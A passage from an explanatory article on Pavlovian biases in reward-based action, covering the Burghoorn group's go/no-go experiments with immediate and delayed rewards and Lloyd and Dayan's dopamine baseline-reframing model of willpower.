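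People pressed on an estimated 60% of trials with an immediate reward and 52% of those with a delayed one. The difference in the raw data was only 4 percentage points, whereas studies that compare rewards with punishments typically find 13. When Burghoorn and colleagues analysed the two kinds of gem separately, the effect was statistically significant only for gems that required holding back. On these trials, a player who pressed for the immediate reward acted like the pigeon, because a wrong press won nothing, now or later.

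The immediate reward may have had a stronger effect simply because people liked it more. Although the two rewards were equally attractive when people chose between them, people who rated each separately gave the immediate one 74 out of 100 and the delayed one 57. The effect was stronger in people with a larger gap between their ratings, but had no detectable link with how easily tempted people said they were. An earlier experiment by the same group, which used cues irrelevant to the task, found no effect of delay.

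The basic result held up in a larger study. In *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population*, Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with 389 people and found an effect of about the same size, this time for both kinds of gem. Individuals again varied a great deal. That variation is hard to interpret while researchers are still working on how well such games measure individuals. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for the version with rewards and punishments.

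### Turning the push around

Dayan and colleagues suggest that willpower might partly consist of lowering the Pavlovian weight. In *Reframing dopamine*, Lloyd and Dayan (2023) propose a different method, which keeps the weight fixed and changes the baseline the animal compares its prospects with. Suppose a rat must keep still to win a large reward worth 1, and it succeeds 70% of the time. With a baseline of zero, the signal for that trial is worth 0.7, which promotes movement. If the rat takes success for granted, its baseline is 1, so the same signal is a possible loss worth 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which promotes keeping still.

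This fits an experiment in which rats often failed to keep still for a large reward but rarely failed to act for one. When they did keep still, dopamine in part of the striatum rose briefly and then fell below its normal level, even though a large reward was coming. The model predicts higher dopamine on the failed trials, but the recordings, from rather few animals, showed no significant difference. Lloyd and Dayan also offer only tentative explanations for why ordinary learning wouldn't gradually erase the altered baseline.

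A pigeon that could reframe its prospects without effort would gain nothing from having the key covered. If reframing takes effort, covering the key still helps, just as removing the lever helped the rat with a value-free habit.
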